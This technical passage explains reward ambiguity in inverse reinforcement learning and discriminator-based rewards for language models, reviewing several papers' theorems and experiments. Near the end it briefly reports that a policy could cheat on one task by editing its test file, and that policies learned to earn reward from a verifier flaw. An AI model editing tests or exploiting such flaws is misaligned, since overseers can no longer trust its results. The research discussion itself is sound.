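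This condition is sufficient when each action has a deterministic outcome, but not when outcomes are random. If every action at a state led to the same probability distribution over next states, those next states would count as linked, yet we could learn nothing about them from the demonstrator's choices. Rolland and colleagues give the exact requirement, again from Cao, Cohen and Szpruch. They subtract each action's transition probabilities from those of the first action and stack the results in a matrix, whose rank must be one less than the number of states. For deterministic dynamics, this is equivalent to all states being linked.

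The second theorem is that a reward disentangled for all possible dynamics must be state-only. Suppose the learned reward favours one action at some state regardless of its result. Under some dynamics, every action at that state has the same result. A true reward that depends only on the state then makes those actions equally good, but the learned reward still favours one, so the two rewards lead to different policies. Fu and colleagues prove the theorem with the three-state example and its swapped routes.

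Their theorem holds for rewards that depend only on the state and action, but their statement of it also covers rewards that depend on the next state, where it is too strong. If a reward contains the term γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), with s′ the actual next state, the shaping cancels under any dynamics. In the three-state example, such a term would credit the agent for reaching A by any route, and the shaping would still preserve the optimal policy after the swap. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) likewise describes potential shaping as known to preserve optimal policies in every environment.

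### How well AIRL's rewards transferred

Fu and colleagues first tested the theory on random problems with 16 states and 4 actions, where the agent earned a reward only for acting in one state. The state-only version of AIRL recovered the true reward, while the version that could also depend on the action recovered a shaped one. They then used each reward to train new policies under new random dynamics. Policies trained on the state-only reward performed optimally, but those trained on the other did only slightly better than acting at random.

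Fu and colleagues also ran a harder test than the maze with the moved wall, using a simulated four-legged robot. They learned rewards from demonstrations of running forwards, then shrank and disabled the robot's two front legs and trained new policies on those rewards. With AIRL's state-only reward, the robot learned to face forwards and crawl on its hind legs, averaging a score of 130.3 over five runs. With the other methods, it never moved forwards. Policies trained on rewards from Finn and colleagues' method scored about −44, and GAIL's original policy, transferred without retraining, scored −58.8.

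Training on the true reward, however, gave 315.5. The learned reward was good enough to produce a new gait, but its score was only about two-fifths of that. The theorem guarantees exact recovery only if training reaches the optimum and the true reward depends on the state alone.

The state-only restriction can also lower performance when the environment stays the same. On Half-Cheetah, it reduced AIRL's score from 1,840 to 892, though on Swimmer, another simulated robot task, the two versions scored nearly the same. The drop on Half-Cheetah may have occurred because the task's true reward depends partly on actions, which a state-only reward can't represent.

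Two features of the experiments helped AIRL. The demonstrators were policies trained on the true reward, so they were close to optimal, which people often aren't. Fu and colleagues also took the discriminator's negatives from the previous 20 training iterations, because a reward fitted only to the latest policy may lose the signal it gave to earlier ones, making it hard to train a new policy from scratch with that reward.

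### What a single environment can't reveal

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that for a maximum entropy demonstrator in one environment, two rewards lead to the same behaviour exactly when they differ by potential shaping plus changes to situations that have zero probability under the demonstrator's policy. The result also covers environments with continuous states and actions. For example, if the demonstrator could never enter some room, the demonstrations do not constrain the reward there.

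More demonstrations don't remove this ambiguity. The same paper proves that, for rewards that are weighted sums of known features, the squared error in the weights shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. But this error measure excludes differences in the weights that can't be detected from behaviour.

Skalse and colleagues identify another source of ambiguity for rewards that depend on the next state. If an action has several possible outcomes, the demonstrator's behaviour depends only on the average reward over them. For example, if an action leads to X or Y with equal probability, a reward of 1 for both has the same average as −9 for X and 11 for Y. If the dynamics change so that X happens 90% of the time, the first reward still averages 1 but the second averages −7.

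Other pairs of numbers could keep the old average at 1 while producing any new average. So if the dynamics change for every state and action, then for any policy, some reward fits the old demonstrations perfectly and favours that policy in the new environment. The old demonstrations do not constrain the reward for an outcome that was impossible in the old environment.

Changing the discount factor γ is also a problem, because shaping cancels only at the γ used to construct it. A policy trained with γ′ instead receives an extra reward of (γ − γ′)Φ(s′) for entering each state s′. The potential Φ can be arbitrarily large, so this extra reward can outweigh the true reward even if γ changes only slightly. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study ambiguity and transfer under three standard models of the demonstrator. One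 always takes a best action, and the other two take better actions more often than worse ones. They argue that we should expect the ambiguity to be irreducible, and so need to know how large it is.

Skalse and colleagues propose that the ambiguity is harmless if every reward that fits the data gives the same result in the intended application. Training an optimal policy in the original environment meets this criterion if those rewards differ only by shaping. Training one in a different environment generally doesn't, although Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) proved in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a reward learned in one environment transfers approximately to others with sufficiently similar dynamics.

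When the criterion isn't met, most methods pick one of the rewards that fit and treat it as the true one. Lazzati and Metelli (2025) object in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that this choice has no clear justification and gives no estimate of the possible loss. They recommend the decision with the smallest worst-case loss over all the rewards that fit.

In the three-state example with swapped routes, suppose that the true reward and the shaped one are the only candidates. Always choosing a risks a loss of 2 per trip, and so does always choosing b. Choosing at random is the most cautious option because it reduces the worst-case expected loss to 1, but it leaves the demonstrator's objective unknown. Lazzati and Metelli accept that in some problems even the most cautious decision has an unacceptable worst case, and that these problems call for more feedback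 or a weaker guarantee.

### Demonstrations from several environments

Watching the same demonstrator under different dynamics is one useful kind of extra feedback. In the three-state example, the demonstrator would choose *a* before the swap and *b* after it. The shaped reward predicts *a* both times, so the second set of demonstrations rules it out.

Rolland and colleagues worked out exactly when demonstrations from two environments are enough to identify the reward. Each environment has a family of shaping changes that would leave the demonstrator's behaviour there unaltered, and only changes in both families remain possible. The learner can therefore recover the reward up to a constant if and only if the two families share only constants. This amounts to a rank condition on a matrix built from the two sets of transition probabilities and discount factors. Observing two demonstrators in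 the same environment is sometimes enough if they discount the future differently.

Demonstrations from any number of environments can't fully identify the reward if the state includes something that actions can't influence, such as the weather or the stock market. People can't show how much they like sunshine through choices that have no effect on the weather. This ambiguity does no harm unless someone reuses the reward where actions do affect such things.

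The rank condition also assumes that the learner knows each demonstrator's policy exactly. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's 2024 paper uses a counterexample to show how badly the learner can do without this knowledge. The counterexample has two states, one with a reward of 1 per step and the other with a reward of 0. In the first environment, the next state is the zero-reward state with probability 0.75, whatever the agent does. In the second, that probability is 0.25, except that one action in the zero-reward state raises the probability of staying there by a small amount δ.

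The demonstrator has no control in the first environment and almost none in the second, so it would behave nearly the same whether it was trying to reach the worthless state or avoid it. The true reward with its sign reversed fits the first set of demonstrations perfectly, and fits the second with an error that shrinks to zero as δ does. The rank condition still holds for every δ above zero. In a third environment where actions matter more, a policy trained on the reversed reward loses about 4.81. For comparison, earning 1 at every step forever would be worth 10 at the discount factor of 0.9.

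The rank condition tests only whether the two families of shaping changes differ, but a learner with limited data also needs to know how much. The paper measures this with an angle θ between the families, which is close to zero when they nearly coincide. If the learned reward explains both demonstrators to within an error ε̂, then the loss in any new environment is at most

ε̂ / (C · sin²(θ/2))

where C depends on the problem. Reducing the angle from 60 degrees to 6 makes this bound about 91 times larger. C can also be tiny. With γ = 0.9 and four actions, one factor in its explicit form for maximum entropy demonstrators multiplies the bound by 4¹², or about 17 million. The bound describes the worst case, and Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour leave open when it could be improved.

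Their experiment supports the claim that the angle matters. Two demonstrators crossed a simulated grid, one with a north wind and the other with an east wind. The learner received between 1,000 and 1 million demonstrations from each. When stronger winds made the two environments more different, the learned reward transferred better to a south wind and to a windless grid with relabelled actions.

If the variety of environments matters, it makes sense to choose them deliberately. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for doing this. It suits settings where the environment is easy to change but demonstrations are hard to obtain, such as a robotics laboratory that can alter an object's friction but needs a skilled operator for each demonstration.

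The method first cycles through the available environments to get a rough estimate of the reward. For each environment, it then calculates how much the demonstrator's behaviour would change if the reward varied in ways that earlier demonstrations left uncertain. It collects the next demonstration in the environment where that change would be largest, updates the estimate and repeats.

Villin and colleagues prove that the worst loss across the available environments falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. Their result for a new environment adds a second term, which depends on aspects of the reward that none of the available environments can reveal. More demonstrations never reduce this term, so the choice of environments limits what the learner can achieve.

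They tested the method on random problems with 20 states and 5 actions. Each learner received 100 demonstrations from a set of ten environments and was scored by its worst loss across 1,000 new ones. In one kind of set, the environments all differed from each other to a similar degree, while in the other the differences were uneven. The table gives the losses multiplied by 100.

| Method | Similar differences | Uneven differences |
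|---|---|---|
| Active choice, no initial cycle | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active choice after an initial cycle | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Each environment in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| IRL in one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Behavioural cloning in one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| GAIL in one environment | 26.62 | 96.06 |

Most of the benefit in the first column comes from using a variety of environments, since taking each environment in turn did almost as well as choosing them actively. Active choice helped more when some environments were much more informative than others. The initial cycle, which the proof requires, slightly hurt performance in practice.

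The bottom rows bear directly on discriminator-derived rewards. IRL in a single environment did worse than copying the demonstrator's behaviour, even though the usual argument for learning a reward is that it transfers better than a policy. Training new policies on GAIL's reward did worst of all, which is unsurprising because the discriminator should end up scoring everything the same. The problems were small and the demonstrators behaved exactly as the learner assumed, so the results show the effect of ambiguity without the complications of human behaviour.

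In a second experiment, the learner chose among 100 random mazes with three goals of different value. Without the initial cycle, it did as well with 20 demonstrations from mazes it chose as with 100 from mazes taken in turn. It often picked mazes in which the demonstrator couldn't reach any goal. The demonstrator wandered at random there, which showed that no ordinary square was worth more than another.

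### Telling goals from flaws

All of these results assume that the learner knows how the demonstrator turns goals into actions. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops this assumption. It describes a person as a reward R and a planner p that converts any reward into a policy. The planner includes all the person's skill, biases and mistakes. The learner observes the policy p(R) and has to infer both R and p.

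Without restrictions on the planner, any reward fits any behaviour. Someone who always chooses a in the three-state example might want to reach A and plan well, or want to reach B and reliably do the opposite of what would get them there, or want nothing and follow a fixed rule that happens to lead to A. Demonstrations from more environments wouldn't distinguish the first two explanations. Both predict b after the swap, and they agree in every other environment too, because reversing both the reward and the planner leaves behaviour unchanged. The third explanation also still fits if the fixed rule covers every environment.

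Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation of the demonstrations isn't enough to single out the intended objective. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that outputs the planner and the reward. Any complete explanation contains enough information to compute the policy, so it can't be much simpler than the policy. But a few extra instructions turn the policy into an absurd explanation, such as that the person wants nothing and just follows the policy, or that their only goal is to do whatever they in fact do. These absurd explanations are therefore among the simplest available.

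A realistic account of human biases should take more instructions to write as a program, and its exact reverse can be written by adding little more than two minus signs. The argument is partly informal because program length depends on the programming language, and one could design a language in which the right explanation is short. Armstrong and Mindermann rely on the claim that no reasonable language would have this property.

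If a learner can't rule out any reward, then whatever policy it adopts will be at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake under some possible reward. Nobody seriously believes that demonstrators want the opposite of what they pursue, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this belief doesn't come from the demonstrations. They call it a normative assumption, which someone has to build into the learner. They add that people often agree about when others are being irrational, so people must share some of these assumptions.

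Most IRL methods, such as maximum entropy IRL, assume that demonstrators make worse choices less often, so these methods can treat a repeated error as a preference. Skalse and Abate describe several attempts to model demonstrators more realistically, for example as people who give too much weight to immediate rewards or are unusually sensitive to risk. They cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which a wrong model of the demonstrator led to large errors in the inferred reward, and a more accurate model reduced them. This result is encouraging, but building a more accurate model requires knowing which biases the demonstrators have.

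Another option is to learn the planner from data. If the learner knows the true reward for some tasks, it can observe how people fall short in those tasks and allow for the same flaws in others. In 2019, Shah and colleagues tried learning the planner and the reward in separate steps and ran into significant practical difficulties. Learning both at once from behaviour alone runs into Armstrong and Mindermann's problem again.

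Other kinds of data, such as people's comparisons between two outcomes, can also rule out some rewards. Lazzati and Metelli treat each piece of feedback as a constraint that the true reward must satisfy, so combining several leaves fewer candidates. But turning a comparison into a constraint requires an assumption about how people's judgements relate to what they want. Like demonstrations, these judgements are behaviour and can contain mistakes.

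Any model of the demonstrator will contain some error, so Skalse and Abate ask how much harm that error does. The problem might be manageable if a slightly wrong model always gave a slightly wrong reward, but insurmountable if a small error could produce a completely wrong reward. The results on transfer are mixed on this question. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's 2024 guarantees still apply to imperfect demonstrators, with an extra error term for how far they fall short of optimal. Villin and colleagues prove a similar result, with an error proportional to the demonstrator's distance from optimal.

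Small flaws in the demonstrations are therefore tolerable if the environments are varied enough. Without that variety, as in the two-state counterexample, a tiny departure from optimal behaviour can make the reversed reward explain the demonstrations as well as the true one. Variety helps much less when the demonstrator makes the same serious mistake everywhere, because a reward that values the mistake can fit the demonstrations in every environment.

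## Which of the ambiguity and transfer results hold for text generation?

Potential shaping creates no ambiguity in text generation if each response gets a single score. It does create ambiguity when designers score individual tokens or reasoning steps, and AIRL's restriction to state-only rewards doesn't remove it. The results about changed dynamics don't apply to a model that answers one prompt and stops, but they matter for models that use tools or hold conversations.

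### Text as a decision problem

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, set out the usual token-level version of the decision problem. Each state is a prefix, meaning the prompt plus the tokens written so far. An end token finishes the response, and no reward follows it. Rewards are normally undiscounted (γ = 1). *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) uses the same set-up and gives every token a reward of zero except the last, which receives the score for the whole response.

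In text generation, unlike in a maze, each action has exactly one possible result and each state, or prefix, contains its full history. A robot in a maze can reach the same spot by many routes, but a prefix can only come from the prefix one token shorter. The possible responses to a prompt therefore form a tree whose branches never rejoin.

Skalse and colleagues described one source of ambiguity in which reward can shift between an action's possible outcomes. It doesn't arise in text generation because the dynamics are deterministic, so appending a token has only one outcome.

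Deterministic dynamics also make IRL and SFT more alike. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) prove that, under these dynamics, maximum entropy IRL and maximum likelihood training give the same answer on any finite set of demonstrations, provided that both search the same set of policies. *Beyond Imitation* (Li, Vu and colleagues, 2025) proves that, at the token level, SFT has the same objective as a form of inverse Q-learning, an IRL method that learns the total future reward of each action. So IRL does not inherently reveal more than SFT about what the demonstrators wanted. Any advantage over SFT must come from assumptions about the reward, from training on the policy's own text, or from the way a network generalises.

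Rafailov and colleagues also prove, under mild assumptions, that every language model is an optimal policy for some token-level reward. This includes a model trained on gibberish, so finding a reward that explains the demonstrations is not in itself a sign of success.

### One score per response

Suppose a learned reward includes a shaping term, Φ(next prefix) − Φ(current prefix), for every token. When we add these terms over a response, the intermediate potentials cancel, leaving Φ(finished response) − Φ(prompt). If every finished response has a potential of zero, shaping changes the total reward by −Φ(prompt), which is the same for all responses to that prompt. GRPO subtracts the mean reward of each prompt's group of responses, so the shaping has no effect on training.

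This follows from simple algebra, and published results for comparisons between responses agree with it. Rafailov and colleagues found that the summed reward contains a leftover term for the prompt, which cancels when two responses share a prompt. Skalse and colleagues proved that noisy comparisons of complete trajectories determine the reward up to shaping and the rewards of unreachable transitions. If people also compare trajectories with different starting points, the shaping potential must be the same at every starting point. For text, that would leave one unknown constant overall instead of one per prompt. The prompt constants matter only when someone compares scores across prompts, for example to decide which answered question most needs a human check.

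The condition that finished responses have zero potential is essential because each finished response is a separate state, so a potential could otherwise add any number to any response and turn any reward into any other. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) gives this condition as the only requirement on the potential in finite-length tasks. *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (2026) describes a reward that doesn't meet it and so isn't pure shaping. The reward measures how many points of a reference solution a response has reached. It rises from 0 to 1 for a successful solution but may level off for a failed one, so failed solutions can finish with different totals. This partial credit may well help training, but it changes the objective.

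Papers disagree about whether the potential may change during training. *Length Value Model* (2026), which uses shaping to reward progress towards the end of a response, warns that the standard guarantee no longer applies directly if the potential changes along with the policy. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* maintains that the guarantee still holds. For GRPO, the sum above shows that the same version of the potential must score every token of every response in a group, though the potential can change between groups. Any shaping in a co-trained discriminator's total reward is therefore harmless if designers update the discriminator only between groups.

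With one score per response, then, the wrong polished answer can still outrank the correct terse one, but shaping isn't the cause.

### Scores for tokens and steps

A process reward gives each token or reasoning step its own score, and here the demonstrations leave a real choice open. Suppose a three-step solution goes wrong at the second step, and the true reward is −1 for a wrong final answer. Shaping can move that penalty anywhere:

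| Where the penalty falls | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the end | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| At the mistake | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Before the mistake | −1 | 0 | 0 |

A potential of −1 after step 2 turns the first row into the second, and a potential of −1 after both steps 1 and 2 turns it into the third. All three rewards lead to the same optimal policy and would produce the same demonstrations, but only the second would help someone find the mistake.

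One way to settle the choice is to use the demonstrators' log-probability for each token. For a maximum entropy demonstrator with β = 1,

log ρ(token | prefix) = r + V(next prefix) − V(prefix)

where V is the value of continuing from a prefix. This is the true reward r shaped with V as the potential. Rafailov and colleagues prove that every family of rewards related by shaping contains one of this form. Enough demonstrations would determine these scores, but choosing them over other members of the family is a convention.

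The convention often makes sense because a mistake is usually something that demonstrators rarely write at that point. For example, in a question about overtime pay, Li and colleagues changed the correct calculation, 5 × 1.2 × 10 = 60, to 5 × 2.2 × 10 = 110, and scored each token by how much its log-probability had risen during the second half of SFT. The first "2" in 2.2 got a low score. This is a single example with an error they inserted, and an unusual but good word could also get a low score because demonstrators rarely write it.

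Li and colleagues used the rise in log-probability because log-probability is never positive, so a policy rewarded with it can increase its total reward by stopping early. Their score has the same form as a discriminator's logit, with the halfway checkpoint in place of the policy. They used this score and 100,000 demonstrations to train four models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, and the trained models consistently beat SFT in head-to-head comparisons.

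Their theoretical guarantees give weaker support to the idea that this score recovers the intended reward. One is that if the learned reward rises by m, the true reward rises by at least m − 2Hε, where H is the maximum number of tokens and ε is the largest error on any token. With H = 500 and ε = 0.01, the learned reward would have to rise by more than 10 to guarantee any improvement in the true reward. Another is that the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the policy. But the proof adds a penalty on the reward function and assumes that the penalty has zero slope at the solution. The solution is then whichever reward minimises the penalty, such as one that is zero everywhere, regardless of what the experts demonstrated.

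Designers also have to combine token scores into a score for the response, and most ways of doing this break the cancellation. Fanconi and colleagues take the average so that responses of different lengths are comparable. If a response has T tokens and a true total reward of R, shaping changes its average to (R − Φ(prompt))/T. The leftover term now depends on length. Take two responses with a true reward of 1 and a prompt potential of 5:

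| Length | True total | True average | Shaped total | Shaped average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 1 | 0.10 | −4 | −0.40 |
| 20 tokens | 1 | 0.05 | −4 | −0.20 |

The two responses have equal totals with or without shaping, but averaging over tokens favours the shorter one under the true reward and the longer one under the shaped reward. In a group of these two, GRPO would give the shorter response an advantage of +1 under the true reward and −1 under the shaped reward, with the signs reversed for the longer response. Average log-probability per token has this problem because it contains −V(prompt)/T. Dividing every total in a group by the same number, such as the group's average length, would avoid it.

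The sparse version of Fanconi and colleagues' method avoids the problem because the discriminator scores only the last token and every earlier token inherits that score, which makes the average equal to the final score. The versions that score every token, or one token in fifteen, can still have the problem. Fanconi and colleagues also limit token rewards to a fixed range during training and give later tokens more weight when ranking finished responses. Either step can prevent the intermediate potentials from cancelling.

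*AIRL-S* (Jin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) scores a chain of reasoning by its lowest step reward when searching for good answers. Suppose chain A has step rewards of 0.5 and 0.5, and chain B has 0.2 and 0.3. A has both the higher total and the higher minimum. A potential of 0.6 after A's first step changes A's rewards to 1.1 and −0.1. A's total is still 1, but B now has the higher minimum.

### Why state-only rewards don't help

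Making the reward depend only on the state, as AIRL does, restricts the reward in a maze, where the agent's position doesn't determine how it got there. In text generation, the state after each choice is the prefix including the new token, so a state-only reward can favour any token after any prefix. A shaped reward is also state-only, because the shaping term Φ(next prefix) − Φ(current prefix) can be computed from the next prefix alone by deleting its last token to get the current one.

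Fu and colleagues' theorem for AIRL also requires all states to be linked, either directly or through a chain of links. In a tree, two prefixes are directly linked only if they share a parent, so no chain can connect prefixes with different parents. For example, a vocabulary of two tokens and responses of exactly three tokens give 15 prefixes, counting the prompt. The theorem requires all 15 to be in one group, but they form seven separate pairs, with the prompt on its own.

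Fu and colleagues' proof also shows that the potential has to be equal at prefixes with the same parent but can differ from one set of siblings to the next. This leaves one free number for each parent, which is enough to reproduce any shaping of intermediate steps. More demonstrations would not remove this freedom, but a coarser definition of the state might, if different texts could lead to the same state. For example, a reward for a coding agent could depend only on the files the agent has produced, but then it couldn't reflect the reasoning that led to them.

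The language-model methods named after AIRL don't use its full remedy. Fanconi and colleagues' R-AIRL uses an ordinary classifier that outputs one logit per token and leaves out the policy probability. Jin and colleagues keep AIRL's formula, exp f/(exp f + π), and apply it to whole reasoning steps, but they don't split f into a state-only reward and a shaping term.

Both methods train the discriminator to classify partial responses. By the same argument as for whole responses, the optimal logit for a prefix is the log ratio of its probabilities in the two training sets, apart from corrections for the sets' sizes and any weighting by length. This log ratio is the sum of the log ratios of the tokens so far, so adding up the logits counts earlier tokens more times than later ones. Suppose one response has token log ratios of 2, −1 and −1, and another has −1, −1 and 2. Both have a total log ratio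 of 0. The running totals are 2, 1 and 0 for the first response and −1, −2 and 0 for the second, so the logits add up to +3 and −3, and the first response gets more reward only because its demonstration-like token came first.

Taking the difference between neighbouring logits recovers each token's own ratio. Fanconi and colleagues do something close to this when they look for mistakes by finding where the reward falls most sharply. Their procedure therefore has a theoretical basis that using the raw scores would lack.

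Jin and colleagues' step scores have a more specific meaning because of where their references come from. They are mainly the policy's own solutions, kept only if the final answer was right. If all of them came from the current policy, Bayes' rule would make the ideal logit for a partial solution

log [P(right answer | solution so far) / P(right answer | prompt)]

Suppose the policy solves a problem 25% of the time. A step that raises its chances to 50% gets a score of log 2, or 0.69, and one that lowers them to 5% gets −1.61. These scores track correctness, but the information comes from checking final answers, and demonstrations alone wouldn't provide it.

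Keeping π in the formula also causes a practical problem. A reasoning step of 50 tokens, each with a probability of 0.6, has a log-probability of about −25.5. If f starts near zero, the discriminator gives every such step a probability close to 1 of being a reference, so f must first learn to match these large negative numbers.

The formula becomes harder still to use when the policy reasons before answering but the references contain only answers. It then needs the policy's probability of giving answer a to prompt x by any line of reasoning:

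π(a|x) = sum over all reasoning texts z of π(z|x) · π(a|x,z)

The policy can calculate the probability of an answer after one particular line of reasoning, but summing over every possible line is infeasible. Sampling some of them gives a rough estimate, but if only one in a thousand leads to the reference answer, eight samples will miss it about 99% of the time and make the answer look nearly impossible. An ordinary classifier avoids this problem because it needs only examples of answers, not their probabilities. This suits the method of Bou and colleagues, whose discriminator receives only the final answer, but the classifier learns the ratio ρ/π and does not recover ρ separately.

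### When the dynamics change

Single-turn text has no equivalent to moving a wall in a maze, with the minor exception of a new length limit, which ends some responses that would have continued.

Each prompt starts its own tree, so new prompts share no states with the old ones. Skalse and colleagues point out that no guarantee is possible when two environments have very different reachable states, because the learned reward then depends mostly on the learning algorithm's inductive bias (how it tends to generalise). A discriminator may still work well on new prompts, but only experiments can show that. Changing the policy keeps the same trees but leads the model down different branches, where the discriminator may have had little training.

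The dynamics can change when the policy interacts with tools or people. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Self-Distilled Reward Shaping* (2026) models such tasks as interactions with a partially observed environment. The state includes search results, error messages or a user's replies, which the policy didn't choose and can't fully predict. A search engine may update its index, or a new group of users may react differently to the same question.

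Shaping still cancels in this setting if designers calculate it from what happened. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) uses potentials that depend on the whole interaction so far, and requires a potential of zero at the end and the same discount factor in the shaping and the return. A reward that scores a decision before its result is known can favour the wrong choice when success rates change. Suppose search tool A finds the right document 90% of the time and tool B finds it 10%, and finding it is worth 1. If nothing else differs, a maximum entropy demonstrator with β = 1 has a log-probability for choosing A that is 0.8 higher than for B. If the success rates are later reversed, B is better by 0.8, but a reward based on the old log-probabilities still favours A by 0.8.

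Letting the discriminator read the complete transcript doesn't fix this. If the demonstrators and the policy use the same tools, the probability of each tool response is the same for both and cancels from the ratio. The ideal logit therefore depends only on how typical the model's own tokens are. A lucky search scores no higher than an unlucky one unless what the model writes afterwards is more typical of the demonstrators. If the demonstrators used different tools, the probabilities don't cancel, and the discriminator may identify the demonstrations from something as trivial as the dates in the search results.

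Random responses also break the exact match between IRL and maximum likelihood. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that, on finite data, the two objectives then differ by a term that reflects how lucky the demonstrators were. But with agents, unlike with single-turn text, designers can watch the same demonstrators work with different tools. This could narrow down the possible rewards, much as demonstrations from several environments did in control tasks.

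### Responses that nobody writes

Almost all possible responses will be missing from both the demonstrations and the policy's samples, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰ different responses of 100 tokens. In theory, unlimited data from a maximum entropy demonstrator would eventually include every response, since such a demonstrator gives every token some probability.

If ρ and π are both practically zero for a response, its score has almost no effect on the discriminator's training objective. The score then depends on how the network generalises from other text. A strange response might score highly because it shares a few features with the demonstrations.

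Skalse and colleagues show that if the demonstrator in IRL is optimal, rewards in states it never visits can be almost anything, as long as they don't make those states worth visiting. A discriminator trained on a fixed set of samples has no such limit. Co-training supplies one indirectly. When the policy starts producing a strange response with a high score, that response becomes a negative example and its score should fall. Ye and colleagues' frozen discriminator had no such correction, which may be why their policy could drift into such long responses. Even co-training corrects only the errors that the policy has found, so a saved discriminator may still contain others that a new policy could exploit.

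## Can a discriminator alone teach a model to give correct answers?

A discriminator alone can teach a model to give correct answers on some tasks. When answers are short and a language model can check them, policies trained only on a discriminator's score have come close to policies trained with a verifier, and sometimes matched them. On bug fixing, the same kind of reward kept the policy's edits small and human-like but did not improve its accuracy. All of these tasks have a verifier, but in the discriminator-only runs the researchers use it only to measure the policy's accuracy.

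### What correct demonstrations make possible

In the earlier three-answer example, the demonstrators were wrong a quarter of the time. In most of the experiments below, nearly all the demonstrations are correct, which changes what an ideal discriminator computes. Suppose a question has exactly one right answer, every demonstration gives it, and the policy gives it with probability p. Putting ρ = 1 and π = p into the formula for the optimal score gives

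D* = 1/(1 + p) for the right answer, and D* = 0 for every wrong answer

If the policy is right a quarter of the time, an ideal discriminator scores its right answers 0.8 and its wrong answers 0. GRPO turns these scores into the same advantages as a verifier's rewards of 1 and 0, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the factor of 0.8. On such a task, an ideal discriminator is as good as a verifier, so success depends on whether a real discriminator can tell right answers from wrong ones.

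If a question has several right answers, the ideal score also depends on which ones the demonstrators prefer. A right answer that they never write scores 0, just like a wrong one.

Real discriminators make mistakes, but their rewards can still be useful. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of verifiers that make errors. If a verifier randomly accepts a share a of wrong answers and rejects a share b of right ones, the average reward gap between right and wrong answers shrinks from 1 to 1 − a − b. With a = 0.3 and b = 0.2, the gap is 0.5, so training still pushes the model toward right answers, but more slowly. In one of the studies, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark after training with rewards reversed on 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% under clean rewards.

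Errors that the policy can learn to trigger do much more damage. In another study, a verifier accepted wrong answers if they contained the word "python", and accuracy ended at 0.6% instead of 85.6%. A discriminator therefore has to rank the policy's answers better than chance and give the policy no easy way to earn reward for wrong ones.

### Three tasks with a hidden verifier

Bou and colleagues designed Reinforced Adversarial Learning (RAL) for tasks without a verifier, but first tried it on three tasks that have one. The policy and the discriminator are separate models from the Qwen3 family. The discriminator outputs a single token without reasoning first, A for a reference answer or B for a policy answer. The reward is the probability of A.

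In the first task, a policy with 0.6 billion (0.6B) parameters multiplied two four-digit numbers. In the second, Countdown-Code, a 1.7B policy had to combine three or four numbers into a target using basic arithmetic. It had to write its expression into a Python file, but it could also edit the file that tested the expression, which made cheating possible. In the third task, an 8B policy converted SMILES strings, which describe molecules as text, into molecular formulas. For aspirin, the string CC(=O)OC1=CC=CC=C1C(=O)O should become C9H8O4.

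Within each task, Bou and colleagues varied the discriminator's size and kept the policy and training settings fixed. The table gives scores on 800 held-out questions per task, with 95% intervals.

| Training signal | Multiplication | Countdown-Code | Molecular formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier | 0.938 ± 0.017 | 0.858 ± 0.024 | 0.679 ± 0.033 |
| Verifier × discriminator of the policy's size | 0.925 ± 0.018 | 0.854 ± 0.024 | 0.776 ± 0.029 |
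| Discriminator of the policy's size | 0.861 ± 0.024 | 0.718 ± 0.031 | 0.773 ± 0.029 |
| Larger discriminator | 0.949 ± 0.016 (4B) | 0.878 ± 0.023 (32B) | 0.816 ± 0.027 (32B) |
| SFT | 0.005 ± 0.008 | 0.449 ± 0.034 | 0.945 ± 0.016 |

On multiplication and Countdown-Code, the larger discriminators matched the verifier. They scored 0.011 and 0.020 higher, differences small enough to be sampling error. The comparison also favored them, because Bou and colleagues trained the RAL policies for longer than the baselines and reported the best held-out score from each run, and a longer run has more chances to score high by luck. The 4B discriminator needed about 3,000 steps to match the verifier on multiplication, and the 32B one passed it on Countdown-Code after about 4,000.

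On molecular formulas, the 32B discriminator beat the verifier by 0.137, which is too large a gap to be sampling error. Bou and colleagues suggest that partial credit may explain the gap. When all the answers in a group are wrong, a verifier gives no guidance, but a discriminator might still score C9H10O4 above C8H6O3 for aspirin, because C9H10O4 is closer to the right formula. They found that the discriminator's rewards differed within substantially more groups than the verifier's.

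However, the second row of the table is hard to reconcile with this explanation. Multiplying the verifier's reward by the discriminator's score still gives zero to every answer in an all-wrong group. When a group contains right answers, they should nearly all have the same text and so the same score, which GRPO cancels. The combined reward should therefore work about as well as the verifier alone, but it scored 0.776 and the verifier scored 0.679. Different ways of writing the same formula might explain some of this difference. Ordinary variation between training runs might also contribute. The intervals don't seem to include that variation, since they are about as wide as you would expect from testing on 800 questions. Repeating the runs would show how much of the discriminator's lead comes from variation between runs.

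Bou and colleagues tested the SFT models with reasoning turned off, and the references contain only answers. The SFT score of 0.005 therefore shows that a very small model can't write a seven- or eight-digit product without working it out, not that a discriminator extracts more information from the references than SFT does. On molecular formulas, where written reasoning may matter less, SFT did better than every other method.

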